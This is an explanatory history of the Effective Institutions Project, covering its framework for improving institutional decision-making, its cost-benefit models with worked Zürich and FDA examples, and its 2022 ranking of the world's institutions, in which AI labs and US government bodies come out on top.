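# The Effective Institutions Project: ranking the world's institutions and steering money toward AI governance

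## 2020–2021: a working group asks what a better institutional decision is

The Effective Institutions Project (EIP) is a small nonprofit that tries to improve the decisions of powerful institutions, such as governments, large companies and foundations. Ian David Moss leads it from New York. EIP grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It began in 2020 as a volunteer group, published a method for comparing institutions in 2021 and a ranking in 2022, and then turned mainly to advising donors on AI. All of that work depends on first answering what makes one institution's decision better than another's.

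Moss came to the question through the arts. In *AMA* (Moss, 2021), a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he recalled starting out as a composer and arts administrator. Grantmakers in the Arts' *Meet the bloggers* introduced him as the founder of Createquity, an arts research site, and research director of the arts organisation Fractured Atlas. He then became an independent strategy consultant. For the Democracy Fund, an American foundation, he trained more than 35 staff in forecasting and decision analysis, and recommended changes to how it approved nearly $40 million of grants a year. For the Omidyar Network, he helped design a system that held staff to account for good decision habits rather than results, an idea that reappears in EIP's theory. The Skoll Foundation's *Ian David Moss* profile credits him with guiding more than a quarter of a billion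 dollars in grants and spending over his career.

### Why effective altruists took an interest

In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours published a profile by the researcher Jess Whittlestone that put "improving institutional decision-making" (IIDM) among the world's most pressing problems. The announcement, *New problem profile*, opened with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American intelligence agencies had called it "highly probable" that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took the phrase to mean near certainty, though it could as easily have meant 80 or 70 per cent. On a rival account, the government had already decided to invade, and that decision shaped the intelligence. Training analysts to put numbers on their beliefs might have helped prevent the misreading, but it would have done little if the government had already decided to invade.

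The general argument for the cause is that an institution that makes better decisions should do better on every problem it handles, including problems nobody has noticed yet. 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*, the current version of the profile, keeps this argument but is cautious about it. It estimates that roughly 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the most promising approaches, and reports that the people it consulted disagree a lot about what to do. It also concedes that anyone sure which problem matters most may do better to work on that problem directly.

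Moss started a Facebook group on the subject in 2018. The next year he proposed a meetup at the EA Global conference in London and hosted it with Tamara Borine and Sam Hilton. Borine later recruited Vicky Clayton, a data scientist at a British centre for evidence on children's social care, and Laura Green, co-founder of EA France, then stepped back. In December 2020 Moss, Clayton and Green announced a working group in an EA Forum post, *Improving Institutional Decision-Making*. The group planned to rank institutions, review the evidence on what improves their decisions, write a research agenda, compile a directory of resources and build a community. It had no funding. In the comments under the post, Moss said this was the most likely reason the group might miss its goals, since his paying clients had to come first. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups and their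 funders, an EA fund gave the project $95,000 in 2021.

### What counts as institutional decision-making

The founders' working definition of a key institution was a centrally managed body that could directly allocate outsized funds or set rules, incentives and norms for many people. A commenter pointed out that this left out think tanks, which influence policy without making it, and Moss agreed. By August 2021 the group, now called the Effective Institutions Project, had published a framework that defined an institution more broadly, as a formally organised group of people, usually with some sort of legal entity around it. Agencies, companies and foundations qualify, but "the media" and "the public" do not. The framework defined "decision-making" as everything leading up to an institution's actions that the institution itself controls, from choosing its basic purpose to running a programme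 day to day.

The term IIDM still meant different things to different people, so the IIDM working group ran a survey, asking for answers by 28 April 2021 and inviting sceptics to take part. Respondents rated broad fields of work as in or out of scope, and could also rate 67 narrower topics. The Effective Institutions Project received 74 responses. Of the 67 people who described themselves, about nine in ten belonged to the EA community and about nine in ten lived in North America, Western Europe or Australia. Government and policy was one of the most common areas of experience, at 24 per cent, while nobody reported a background in AI safety or machine learning.

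| Field | At least somewhat in scope | Fully in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-institution governance, leadership and culture | 100% | 77% |
| Group dynamics in decision-making | 100% | 52% |
| How decisions at all levels are made | 96% | 68% |
| Using evidence and data | 95% | 60% |
| Decision support in government and international bodies | 90% | 67% |
| Monitoring and improving performance | 90% | 36% |
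| Improving knowledge about the future | 86% | 27% |
| Individual judgement | 84% | 25% |
| Determining goals and strategies | 62% | 23% |

The bottom row, on goals, matters most for what followed, and it is where people disagreed most. The most common answer was "mostly out of scope", at 27 per cent, just ahead of "fully in scope". Nearly everyone who rated "strategic planning" accepted it as in scope, but no more than six in ten accepted topics such as ethics. The group had also asked for comments on its definition of IIDM, which covered raising both the technical quality of important decisions and their "effective altruism alignment". Of the 43 people who commented, a large majority disliked the part about alignment. Their most common worry was that it might put outsiders off. Several went further and argued that such work should serve an institution's own preferences.

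When asked what the group should do, respondents ranked a synthesis of the evidence on "what works" first, with 53 per cent giving it the top score. Only 9 per cent gave the top score to funding recommendations, which later became a large part of EIP's work.

The survey's sample was small and came largely from people already interested, and the questions measured how people use a label. In the comments on *Refining improving institutional decision-making as a cause area*, the post that reported the results, one reader asked why the group did not go straight to which activities were promising and why, since a debate about scope might be only about words. Another compared the exercise to asking whether cats and dogs fall within animal welfare. Clayton replied that the categories would connect the group to existing professions and their research. That is a reasonable use for the survey, but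 the results are not evidence that any of the listed activities works.

### Two routes and four elements

EIP's framework kept an institution's goals as part of what makes its decisions better. It describes two ways better decisions can improve the world. An institution can adopt more altruistic goals, mainly by considering everyone its decisions affect and not only its voters, customers or members, or it can get better at reaching the goals it already has. A ballot initiative in Zürich did some of both. EA campaigners launched it in 2016, and voters passed a modified version in 2019. It roughly doubled the city's development aid budget and required officials to consider research on cost-effectiveness when spending it.

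EIP defined "better at reaching its goals" by how an institution makes decisions rather than how they turn out, because outcomes also depend on luck. It adapted a scheme that the consultancy Strategic Decisions Group had developed in the 1980s with Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision analysis. The founding post had listed six components of a good decision, which the framework reduced to four elements.

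One is agreement between an institution's stated goals and the goals its behaviour reveals. If an agency's staff care more about keeping their access to power than about the people they serve, EIP advises treating access to power as the agency's real goal. Such a gap can also arise without cynicism. Moss had often seen staff make concessions to convenience until a programme's daily activities implied quite different aims from its mission statement.

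Attention should also match the stakes. Moss described organisations that run routine analyses of inconsequential matters but settle far larger questions in a single meeting or a memo from the chief executive. He proposed a "decision inventory", in which a team lists and ranks its upcoming decisions before analysing any of them.

The third element is the range and promise of the options. Professional teams tend to consider too few alternatives when the stakes are high. Moss's typical case is a founder who sees a problem, immediately thinks of a software platform to solve it, and becomes too attached to the platform to consider anything else. He asked clients to forget their existing programmes for a moment and work backwards from the result they wanted.

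The last area is the accuracy of judgements and predictions, where the intelligence on Iraq is the obvious example. It includes institutional epistemics, which is how an organisation gathers evidence, forms beliefs and makes forecasts before it acts. Research is most developed in this area. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually good predictions, and found that their pooled forecasts beat even the best individuals among them. His team won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. But as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, most of the progress concerns well-defined questions about the near future, and little is known about how much large institutions change what they do in response to better forecasts.

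### Choosing an intervention

A good forecast is no use to an organisation that ignores it, so EIP borrowed the COM-B model from research on behaviour change to judge whether a reform would take hold. In this model, people change their behaviour when they have the capability, opportunity and motivation to do so. EIP roughly divides interventions into technical ones, such as training and prediction markets (where people bet on future events), and socio-political ones, such as anti-corruption measures and advocacy, which shift incentives and power. It suggests checking any proposal against COM-B, at least informally, before trying it.

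An exchange under the founding post shows why the check matters. Moss wrote that in two decades he had never seen a subject so well studied and so plainly relevant get so little support inside organisations. Hilton, who had worked in government, replied that his experience was the "polar opposite". He said that advice and tools for good decisions were plentiful there, and that analysts did vast amounts of work before a leader decided in favour of a friend, a party donor or himself. In COM-B terms, Moss's clients lacked capability and perhaps opportunity, while Hilton's ministers lacked motivation, which another forecasting course would not have given them. Hilton expected work on institutions and their incentives to achieve more than work on decision-making. Governments are among the most powerful institutions, so his objection applies to much of what EIP hoped to do.

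### Competence in the service of bad goals

There is a worse possibility than a wasted course: the training succeeds, and the institution uses its new skill to do harm. Lizka V (2021), in *Disentangling “improving institutional decision-making”*, an essay written during an internship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, made this the central problem of the field. The essay separates two kinds of work that shared the IIDM label. Value-neutral work improves decision-making without regard to what an institution wants; examples are general forecasting tools and voting reform. Value-oriented work either tries to improve an institution's aims or offers technical help only to institutions whose aims are already good. A rough formula carries the argument:

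benefit = value-alignment × decision quality × other factors

Alignment can be negative. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's alignment with the public good is −0.5 and that training raises its decision quality from 0.4 to 0.8. With the other factors fixed at 1, the training doubles the company's harm, moving its effect from −0.2 to −0.4. The essay's example is an institution that wants only to open giant factory farms. Improving an institution's aims can also do harm, though Lizka V thought this rare. An animal welfare group so inept that it turns the public against its cause would do more damage if it took up a more important cause.

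Value-neutral work could still do good overall if most institutions have fairly benign goals, or if benign institutions adopt new tools sooner. Moss defended the second possibility in reply to the essay. He argued that professional networks are so closed off from one another that a tool open to everyone may in practice spread mostly among well-meaning people, and he believed something like this was happening with the forecasting site Metaculus. This is plausible, but he offered no data. The argument also seems weakest for the institutions EIP cared about most, since a powerful government or company can hire whatever expertise it likes.

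EIP's own framework, published a few weeks before the essay, does not rely on that guess. In it, EIP warns that work on technical quality takes an institution's goals as given, and reserves decision-making techniques for institutions that meet a minimal threshold, which is that better decisions there should not benefit the institution at the world's expense. EIP would therefore check an institution's goals before offering it forecasting or any other tool. This was a firmer position than at the founding, when Clayton told a commenter that the group did not yet know whether it would try to change people's goals. Whether an institution meets the threshold is still a matter of judgement, and its stated mission cannot settle the question, because stated and real goals often differ, according to EIP's account of decision quality.

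### Two measures of a better world

Checking an institution's goals also requires a standard. EIP declined to pick one moral theory. It supplied two measures and built its framework so that users could swap in others.

A neartermist judges actions by their effects on people in the coming years. To measure these effects, EIP chose the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which extends a measure from health economics to a person's overall quality of life. One WELLBY is a one-point increase in one person's life satisfaction, scored from 0 to 10, for one year. A longtermist judges actions mainly by their effects on the very long future, which could contain far more people than are alive now. Nobody can survey those people, so EIP used a proxy, the reduction of existential risk, meaning the risk of an event that destroys humanity or permanently and drastically limits its future.

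Moss had doubts about longtermism himself. In March 2021 he said it felt "kind of imperialist, or at least foolish" to try to steer a distant age that people today know almost nothing about. He made an exception for dangers concrete enough to matter within present lifetimes, and named AI and nuclear war. He reasoned that if an action today would make a huge difference hundreds of generations from now, the case for it should still look strong over the next hundred years. A commenter objected that if humanity were certain to die out in a century anyway, preventing its extinction before then would be worth much less, so the case for prioritizing such work over malaria nets depends on guesses about what comes later.

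An institution's importance depends on the measure. Zürich's aid budget can produce thousands of WELLBYs a year but hardly affects the risk of human extinction, while an agency that seldom affects most people's daily lives may matter a great deal in a pandemic. EIP therefore wrote separate questions for each measure when it turned the framework into cost-benefit models.

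## 2021: a method for comparing institutions

EIP's August 2021 framework contains two cost-benefit models. The specific-strategy model is for assessing a concrete plan to change one institution, as a funder might do when reading a grant application. The generic-strategy model gives a rough upper bound on the gains from improving an institution, without requiring a plan, and EIP built it to compare many institutions at once. A user could find large opportunities with the generic model, then use the specific one to look for good plans among them.

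Nobody knows most of the inputs well, so the Effective Institutions Project recommends entering ranges and running a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the result varies. The project says a small consultancy choosing between clients can skip the arithmetic and use the questions as prompts.

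### A concrete plan for one institution

The specific-strategy model has three terms: opportunity, risk and cost. EIP's questions and worked example imply that they combine like this:

net benefit per dollar = (opportunity − risk) / cost

Opportunity is the good that the user's own involvement should add. The user estimates how much the reform would change the chosen outcome (WELLBYs or existential risk) if the institution adopted it, and how long the effect would last. A reform may not last long where rival factions are fighting for control. The user then estimates how far their support raises the plan's chance of success, and whether it also changes the size of the effect. A funder who joins a campaign that was going to win anyway adds little, however good the reform. Indirect benefits, such as lessons for reformers elsewhere, can go in too, but EIP advises caution because almost any project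 can claim some. Leaving out these extras and any discount for later years, the calculation is roughly:

opportunity = yearly effect × years it lasts × increase in the chance of success

Risk covers the ways that getting involved could leave things worse. Cost-benefit analyses seldom give this a term of its own. They deal with the ordinary risk, that a plan simply fails, by multiplying the benefit by a probability, and the opportunity term already does that. But multiplying by a probability can only shrink a benefit towards zero, and a botched attempt to reform a powerful institution can do widespread harm. EIP therefore has the user estimate the likelihood and size of four harms separately:

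- The user's involvement makes the plan less likely to succeed, or less valuable if it does.
- The attempt fails and crowds out a better plan for the same institution in the next five years.
- The failure makes it harder to change other important institutions later.
- The plan succeeds, and the institution uses its new skill to benefit its own constituents at everyone else's expense. This is the danger at the centre of Lizka V's essay.

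Cost is in dollars and includes staff time. It covers only what the user spends, because the opportunity term counts only the difference the user makes. For example, a foundation that puts $50,000 into a $1 million campaign enters $50,000. EIP set no minimum chance of success. It was willing to endorse a plan that was unlikely to succeed, unless the plan might do accidental harm or a better option was available.

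### Zürich's aid vote

EIP demonstrated this model on the Zürich ballot initiative, from the perspective of the Effective Altruism Foundation, the group behind the campaign. EIP used calculations by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, to convert aid money into WELLBYs. As a rough benchmark, one WELLBY costs about $250 through cash transfers to poor people and about $25 through anti-malaria programmes that save young children's lives.

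The vote raised the city's aid budget from about $3 million to about $8 million a year. At the cash-transfer rate, the extra $5 million would buy 20,000 WELLBYs a year. EIP expected some of the city's grants to do less good than that, and its simulation gave a range of 700 to 25,000.

| Input | EIP's estimate |
|---|---|
| Yearly effect if the measure passes | 700 to 25,000 WELLBYs |
| How long the effect lasts | 25 to 80 years |
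| Chance of success | 9% with the foundation, about zero without it |
| Similar initiatives elsewhere | 4 to 1,500 WELLBYs |
| Total opportunity | 40 to 20,000 WELLBYs |
| Risk of harm | 0 to 80 WELLBYs |
| Cost | about $220,000, against a forecast of $100,000 |
| **Result per $100,000** | **40 to 10,000 WELLBYs, median 1,600** |

The only harm EIP counted was that a bungled campaign might have put off later ones in other Swiss cities. It gave those campaigns a 5 per cent chance of going ahead if nobody had tried Zürich first, and the Zürich campaign a 10 per cent chance of failing avoidably. It treated the loss to Zürich's taxpayers as too small to matter, since money adds less to the wellbeing of people who already have plenty. Most of the cost was staff time. The foundation spent only about $23,000 in cash, so leaving out staff and volunteer time would have made the campaign look nearly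 ten times as cost-effective.

The median estimate for the campaign was 1,600 WELLBYs per $100,000, compared with 400 for cash transfers and 4,000 for anti-malaria work.

That result depends heavily on the 9 per cent, which was an estimate for a different proposal. It came from the campaign's 2016 fundraising appeal, for a measure that would have sent 1 per cent of the city's budget, about $90 million a year, to highly effective charities. The city council and influential charities reacted badly, and the foundation came to think this version had less than a 1 per cent chance. In 2018 it persuaded the council to put a much smaller counterproposal to the voters, withdrew the original, and gave the new measure a 77 per cent chance. The new measure passed with 70 per cent of the vote.

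EIP therefore combined the probability of a $90 million measure with the benefit of one that added about $5 million. Using 77 per cent would not fix this, because that figure applied only after two years of work had secured the council's support. A better estimate made in 2016 would have given each possible outcome, including a compromise with the council, its own probability and benefit. The foundation later said it had underestimated the chance of a favourable compromise.

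EIP also describes the WELLBYs as what the campaign is "estimated to have generated", although the 9 per cent is a forecast and the measure had already passed. Dividing the median by 0.09, to treat success as certain, gives about 18,000 WELLBYs per $100,000, more than four times the anti-malaria figure. That fits the foundation's own estimate after the vote that each dollar spent had raised the equivalent of $1.40 to $50 for the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The 18,000 figure is the right one for judging what the campaign achieved, but a donor deciding whether to fund a similar campaign still has to allow for losing.

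The low end of EIP's range is harder to explain. A single year at 700 WELLBYs, multiplied by 9 per cent, comes to 63, which is more than the 40 that EIP gives for the whole life of the law. The simulation must have used wider inputs than those in the write-up.

How long the benefits last is also less certain than the law's survival. The previous aid law stood for nearly 50 years, which supports EIP's long horizon, but the new one lets the city reduce or cancel the grants when it runs large deficits. Pomeranz and Kistler, in *Swiss public backs development aid even as politicians cut budgets*, report that only 14 per cent of Swiss voters want less development aid. Public support evidently does not stop politicians from cutting it. (Dina Pomeranz sat on the foundation's advisory board and campaigned for the Zürich measure.)

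### Comparing institutions without a plan

The generic-strategy model replaces the details of a plan with a thought experiment. The user imagines a massive, well-designed but realistic effort to improve an institution's decisions, and estimates how much better the world would be:

potential gain = what is at stake × improvement from a serious effort × share that would not have happened anyway

The three factors correspond to importance, tractability and neglectedness, which effective altruists commonly use to choose problems to work on. The formula has no term for accidental harm, because harm depends on who does the work and how. This omission is one reason EIP treats the result as an upper bound and expects any actual plan to look worse.

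For WELLBYs, the stakes are the difference between the institution's plausible best and worst performance. The user estimates this to the nearest power of ten, once for a typical year and once for an extreme one, such as a year of nuclear conflict for the US military. Over ten years:

stakes = (typical years × stakes in a typical year) + (extreme years × stakes in an extreme year)

Suppose an agency has 10 million WELLBYs at stake in a typical year and 1 billion in an extreme one, and that each year has a 1 in 100 chance of being extreme. The expected numbers of typical and extreme years in the decade are 9.9 and 0.1, so the expected stakes are 9.9 × 10 million plus 0.1 × 1 billion, or 199 million WELLBYs. About half of that comes from extreme years, even though the decade will probably not include one.

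Next, the user scores the agency's expected performance from 0 (its worst) to 100 (its best), with and without the effort. If the effort would raise the score from 50 to 60, it is worth a tenth of the stakes, or about 20 million WELLBYs. If other reformers would have achieved 40 per cent of the improvement anyway, the effort accounts for only about 12 million.

For existential risk, the period is a century and the stakes are a sum over possible catastrophes:

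stakes = sum of (chance of each catastrophe × share of that chance the institution could influence)

The user then estimates how much deliberate reform would improve the outcome if humanity's fate came to depend on this institution, and again subtracts what others would have done anyway. EIP admits that both periods are arbitrary. A longer period captures rarer disasters but makes it easier to overestimate how stable institutions are.

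EIP chose not to convert existential risk into WELLBYs. WELLBYs add up across people, so a common unit would usually favour a very large population with mediocre lives over a smaller one with excellent lives, and EIP did not want to settle that dispute inside a model. One reader objected that preventing extinction matters only for the wellbeing it makes possible, so the two outcomes are comparable in principle. Because the framework keeps them apart, a donor cannot use it alone to choose between thousands of WELLBYs in Zürich and a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

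### The FDA in an emergency

EIP's example for existential risk was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and oversees food safety. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it had to make major decisions quickly with incomplete information, and critics accused it of several missteps. EIP suggested an agency-wide emergency protocol. Better decisions would make the agency less likely to approve something disastrous or hold back something that could stop a crisis from growing.

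The details of the protocol were still undecided, so EIP used the generic model. It took the chance of each catastrophe from a database of published estimates that the researcher Michael Aird had compiled, and supplied the FDA's share itself. It multiplied the ends of the ranges instead of running the simulation.

| Source of risk | Chance over the next century | Share the FDA could influence | Upper bound, in percentage points |
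|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 0.0002% to 3% | 0.1% to 5% | 0.15 |
| Collapse of the food system | 0.005% to 1% | 0.01% to 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Everything else | 1% to 16% | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.016 |
| **Total** | | | **0.171** |

The total is equivalent to a 1-in-600 chance that the FDA's actions decide humanity's future this century. EIP guessed that deliberate reform could remove 60 per cent of the agency's contribution to the risk, since good decisions fit its mission and fairly simple measures, such as better scenario planning, could help a lot. It also guessed that other reformers would achieve half of this anyway:

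0.171 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05 percentage points

That is about a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving humanity's future by improving one agency, which would be an extraordinary return. But nearly nine-tenths of that chance comes from the pandemic row, where EIP multiplied the highest risk estimate in the database by its own highest guess at the FDA's influence. With the lowest estimates, that row is effectively zero.

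EIP called a 1-in-10,000 chance of the FDA deciding humanity's future more plausible than 1 in 600. With that chance, the same steps give 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.003 percentage points. EIP put the likelier gain at 0.0001 to 0.001 points, and does not explain why its method gives three times the top of that range. A factor of three is small compared with the other uncertainties here, but it suggests that EIP reached the final range partly by intuition.

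### Are such numbers better than none?

EIP argued in its defence that someone who refuses to estimate the FDA's importance will still have an impression of it, which will be fuzzier and harder to examine than an estimate. It cited forecasting experiments in which careful estimates beat intuition even under high uncertainty. EIP also hoped that a fixed set of questions would turn up powerful institutions it had not thought of and keep it from favouring the ones it knew best.

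People judge scale badly by intuition alone. On Think Tanks' *From instinct to systematic prioritisation* cites a study in which people gave average answers of $80, $78 and $88 to versions of a question that differed in scope by up to a hundredfold. Institutions may differ in influence by far more, so even crude arithmetic could correct large mistakes.

Moss defended the practice again in 2022, in the discussion under the Effective Institutions Project's *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement*, which applied the generic model. He had considered dropping the model and publishing only a survey of experts, but kept it because changing the inputs had shown him which conclusions held up under different assumptions. Written inputs also let other people find errors. Anyone can check where the 9 per cent in the Zürich case came from, which would be impossible if EIP had only called the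 campaign promising.

Many of the inputs are guesses that nobody can check against events. Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, but nobody will ever observe what share of existential risk the FDA controlled, so nobody can build a track record at estimating it. Even the Zürich campaigners, who knew their city and had a real vote to predict, cut their estimate for their original proposal from 9 per cent to below 1 per cent after the council responded. The unit of measurement is also unsettled. The Unjournal's *Wellbeing Pivotal Questions* project is still collecting expert opinion on how reliable WELLBYs are and how to convert them into standard measures of health.

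EIP thought the models' biggest limitation was that they didn't connect an institution's actions to their final results. The FDA calculation goes straight from the agency's influence to the survival of humanity, with no account of which decision would matter or how. EIP recommended filling this gap with maps of the surrounding system and a detailed theory of change, meaning the steps by which a project is supposed to produce its result.

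Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, illustrates the more detailed approach with a cheap scanner for lead in paint. The funder estimates the probability of each necessary step: regulatory bodies validate the scanner, national regulators use it, and its use leads to less lead in the paint on sale. For grants that are very small or hard to model, it may skip the full calculation and rely on other considerations. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic cause prioritization*, wrote that the funder values the discipline of modelling but tries not to mistake a legible analysis for the truth. Reforming a powerful institution is hard to model, so EIP was using numbers where even a funder that favours them might not.

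An upper bound is also easy to misread as a forecast. EIP's headline figure for the FDA, 0.05 percentage points, is 50 to 500 times the gain it considered likely. An institution with twice the upper bound of another is the better target only if reformers can realise a similar fraction of the potential gain in both. That fraction could differ greatly between a secretive government and a small, receptive company. The tractability estimate is supposed to account for the difference, but it is among the hardest inputs to support with evidence. EIP nonetheless planned to use the generic model to sort the world's most important institutions into tiers.

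## 2022: which institutions came out on top, and why AI dominated

In 2022 the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) published its planned ranking of the world's institutions as a "landscape analysis". EIP wanted to know which institutions offered the greatest opportunities to improve life, both soon and in the far future, and whether those opportunities were concentrated or widely spread. AI companies and US government bodies took most of the top places. The reliability of that result depends first on how EIP chose the institutions it compared.

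### From 1,207 candidates to 41 profiles

Millions of organisations fit EIP's definition of an institution. The team merged existing lists of major employers, private foundations, universities and corporate research spenders, then added government agencies and political parties from the most important countries. This produced a long list of 1,207 institutions.

Two other sources helped shorten the list. The team counted where the members of 55 global commissions worked. These commissions met between 2016 and 2021 on subjects from land use to media freedom, and the United Nations, the World Bank and Oxfam International were among the most common employers. EIP also asked 92 experts, including retired diplomats, foundation executives and journalists, to name at least five of the most powerful or influential institutions in the world. Thirty replied, about a third of whom had some connection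 to effective altruism or longtermism. The US presidency or executive branch, Congress, the Chinese government or Communist Party, and Meta each appeared in more than a third of the replies.

An institution made the short list if at least two experts had named it or it had links to at least four commissions. EIP added a few more by judgement, for a total of 77. Volunteers then wrote profiles of three to five pages on 41 of these, covering how each institution was organised, how it affected people in typical and extreme circumstances, where it was heading and how readily it could change. Authors with no special knowledge of the institution wrote 24 of the profiles from desk research. The other 17 had a knowledgeable author, an outside reviewer or both. None of the 41 reached EIP's higher grade, which required review by several outside experts.

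Finally, the team fed the profiles into its generic-strategy model, which had grown to more than 1,700 variables, and imagined spending $100 million on a well-researched plan for each institution. The whole project took 250 to 300 hours, or at most six or seven hours per profiled institution, and was essentially funded by a $25,000 grant.

### The two top tens

EIP ranked the 41 institutions once by the wellbeing that reform could add over ten years, and again by the existential risk that reform could remove over a hundred. Seven institutions were in the top ten of both rankings.

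| Institution | Top ten | Main reasons EIP gave |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Both | Dominance in cloud computing and deliveries; likely importance in AI; little attention from reformers |
| Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party | Both | Near-total control of policy for 1.4 billion people |
| DeepMind | Both | Leading AI research; existing attention to safety |
| Meta | Both | 3.5 billion users; automated decisions about what they see |
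| OpenAI | Both | Leading AI research; small size and altruistic origins |
| Executive Office of the US President | Both | Military and emergency powers; priorities that shift easily |
| US National Security Council | Both | Access to the president; flexibility |
| Google | Wellbeing | Billions of people using its search engine and YouTube |
| State Council of China | Wellbeing | Economic policy; regulation of AI; openness to expert advice |
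| World Health Organization | Wellbeing | Direct relations with health officials in over 150 countries |
| Alphabet | Existential risk | Ownership of DeepMind |
| European Union | Existential risk | Regulations that other countries and companies tend to follow |
| US Congress | Existential risk | Control of budgets and laws; existential risk not yet a partisan issue |

Several of these 13 entries overlap. Alphabet owned both Google and DeepMind, the National Security Council is part of the Executive Office, and the State Council carries out the party's policy. To limit double-counting, EIP credited a parent body only with its direct influence over a subdivision, such as the power to choose its leader.

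DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highly because both were explicitly trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at intellectual tasks across many fields. EIP thought this could be the most powerful technology ever created and could escape human control. It also saw ways to influence both labs. Many people with ties to effective altruism worked at or with DeepMind, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, sat on OpenAI's board. EIP expected OpenAI's small size, about 250 employees, and its altruistic roots to make it more open to feedback than older institutions. But it noted that OpenAI's focus had moved from safety towards making AI more capable, and that some of its leading safety researchers had left.

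The National Security Council brings together the president's senior officials on defence and foreign affairs. EIP valued its "immense access to authority and resources" and its unusual flexibility. A staff in the low hundreds helped direct military and diplomatic spending of more than $1 trillion a year. The council had also led the US response to Ebola, and EIP could easily imagine it taking on AI risk, in which case planning done in quiet years might help in a crisis.

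### Checking the headline numbers

EIP illustrated the potential gain with a hypothetical donor who spends $100 million a year for ten years on well-designed strategies. The money could do as much good as saving 4 to 30 million lives, or 20 to 200 times as much good as it would at GiveWell's top charities. Alternatively, it could eliminate up to a tenth of all existential risk over the next century. EIP asked readers not to take these figures literally.

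The budget comes to $1 billion, or $100 million for each institution in a top ten. For the wellbeing list, EIP's lower estimate of the gain was 900 million WELLBYs and its higher one was 7 billion:

$1 billion / 0.9 billion WELLBYs ≈ $1.11 per WELLBY

$1 billion / 7 billion WELLBYs ≈ $0.14 per WELLBY

EIP's 2021 benchmark for anti-malaria programmes was about $25 per WELLBY, which would make reform roughly 22 to 175 times as cost-effective. EIP rounded the lower multiple to 20. The upper estimate of 7 billion is nearly eight times the lower estimate of 0.9 billion, so scaling up from 20 gives an upper multiple of about 155. The published upper multiple of 200 is somewhat too high on either calculation, though the uncertainty in the inputs is far larger than this discrepancy.

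After reviewing Aird's database, EIP put total existential risk for the century at about 8 per cent. Reforming all 41 institutions could remove up to 1.2 percentage points, or 15 per cent of that risk. The top ten accounted for a little over 70 per cent of the reduction, or about 0.84 points, which matches the claim of a tenth of the total risk.

One reader was unsure how much the reduction in risk would cost. If ten institutions each received $100 million a year for a century, the total would be $100 billion, and each billion would reduce risk by about 0.01 percentage points, in line with estimates that others had collected. Moss replied that the model was based on a single payment of $100 million to each institution. Each billion would then reduce risk by about one percentage point, a hundred times as much, which the reader called "quite optimistic".

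In the model's entry for the Executive Office of the President, as the same reader described it, reform would halve the existential risk that depended on the office, but 40 per cent of the improvement would have happened anyway, leaving a net reduction of 0.135 percentage points. With Moss's correction, this implies that a donor could remove about a sixtieth of all existential risk for $100 million. People already make enormous efforts to influence the White House, and nothing in the analysis shows that another $100 million could improve its decisions that much.

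Moss said the team had focused more on the order of the institutions than on the absolute numbers. That is a fair defence of the ranking, since an error that inflates every score equally does not change the order. But the comparison with GiveWell requires the absolute numbers to be roughly right.

At first, readers could not check the calculations because EIP had not published the spreadsheet. One said he was not comfortable changing his views based on figures he couldn't see. Moss offered to send the spreadsheet to anyone who asked, but worried that it would circulate without the article's warnings. He then changed his mind and posted it publicly.

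### Why AI came out ahead

The longtermist ranking followed almost directly from the database, whose risk estimates for AI were generally much higher than those for other dangers. In EIP's model, an institution with a little influence over a large risk can therefore rank above one with much more influence over a smaller risk. Suppose AI carries a 5 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and pandemics carry 0.5 per cent. An AI company that could influence 2 per cent of the AI risk would affect 0.1 percentage points of risk. A health agency would have to influence 20 per cent of the pandemic risk to match it.

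The Effective Institutions Project (EIP) regarded the World Health Organization as crucial in a pandemic, but the WHO missed the longtermist top ten because the database put the existential risk from pandemics so low. EIP acknowledged that its ranking would be skewed if the database had drawn too heavily on researchers who were unusually pessimistic about AI.

The ten-year ranking did not depend on the database in the same way, so EIP was surprised that it came out so similar. The method partly explains the similarity. The wellbeing estimates included extreme years, which for some institutions meant global or even existential catastrophes, and EIP credited institutions every year for preparing for them. When EIP left out extreme scenarios, the African Union scored highly, because it serves 1.3 billion people and is still taking shape. The agreement between the two lists is therefore weaker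 evidence than it would be if EIP had measured near-term wellbeing and existential risk independently.

The US presidency, Google, Meta and the Politburo still ranked near the top even on EIP's lower-bound estimates. Large technology companies also scored well for what they already did, such as running social networks and delivering goods. When a reader who worked in AI governance asked whether the method or the choice of experts had favoured AI, Moss replied that most of these institutions were already powerful and would matter to AI for that reason. He made an exception for OpenAI and DeepMind, whose rankings depended mainly on what their technology might become.

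Moss later went further in an EA Forum comment, posted as IanDavidMoss, writing that EIP's rough calculations showed that preventing global catastrophes was hard to beat even for someone who cared only about the next ten years. This holds only for donors willing to act on expected value despite very wide uncertainty. EIP had also not yet included animal welfare in the comparison.

### A theory of change for a short list

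EIP took the results as support for a new way of reforming institutions. It sorted existing efforts by their theory of change:

- **Issue-centred** reformers work on one problem, such as climate change, and approach whichever institutions affect it. They know their subject well, but officials with broader duties may see them as a narrow interest group.
- **Audience-centred** reformers concentrate on one group of decision-makers, such as policymakers in a single country. They can gain great influence there and have little anywhere else. Because nobody coordinates them, some powerful institutions get no attention.
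- **Product-centred** reformers promote one tool to everybody, such as prediction markets or a new voting system. The tool may be good, but it tends to go to the institutions that want it most, and it may not address what is wrong with them.
- **System-centred** reformers look for the best opportunities anywhere, without committing in advance to an issue, an audience or a tool. EIP knew of few if any precedents and proposed to take this approach itself.

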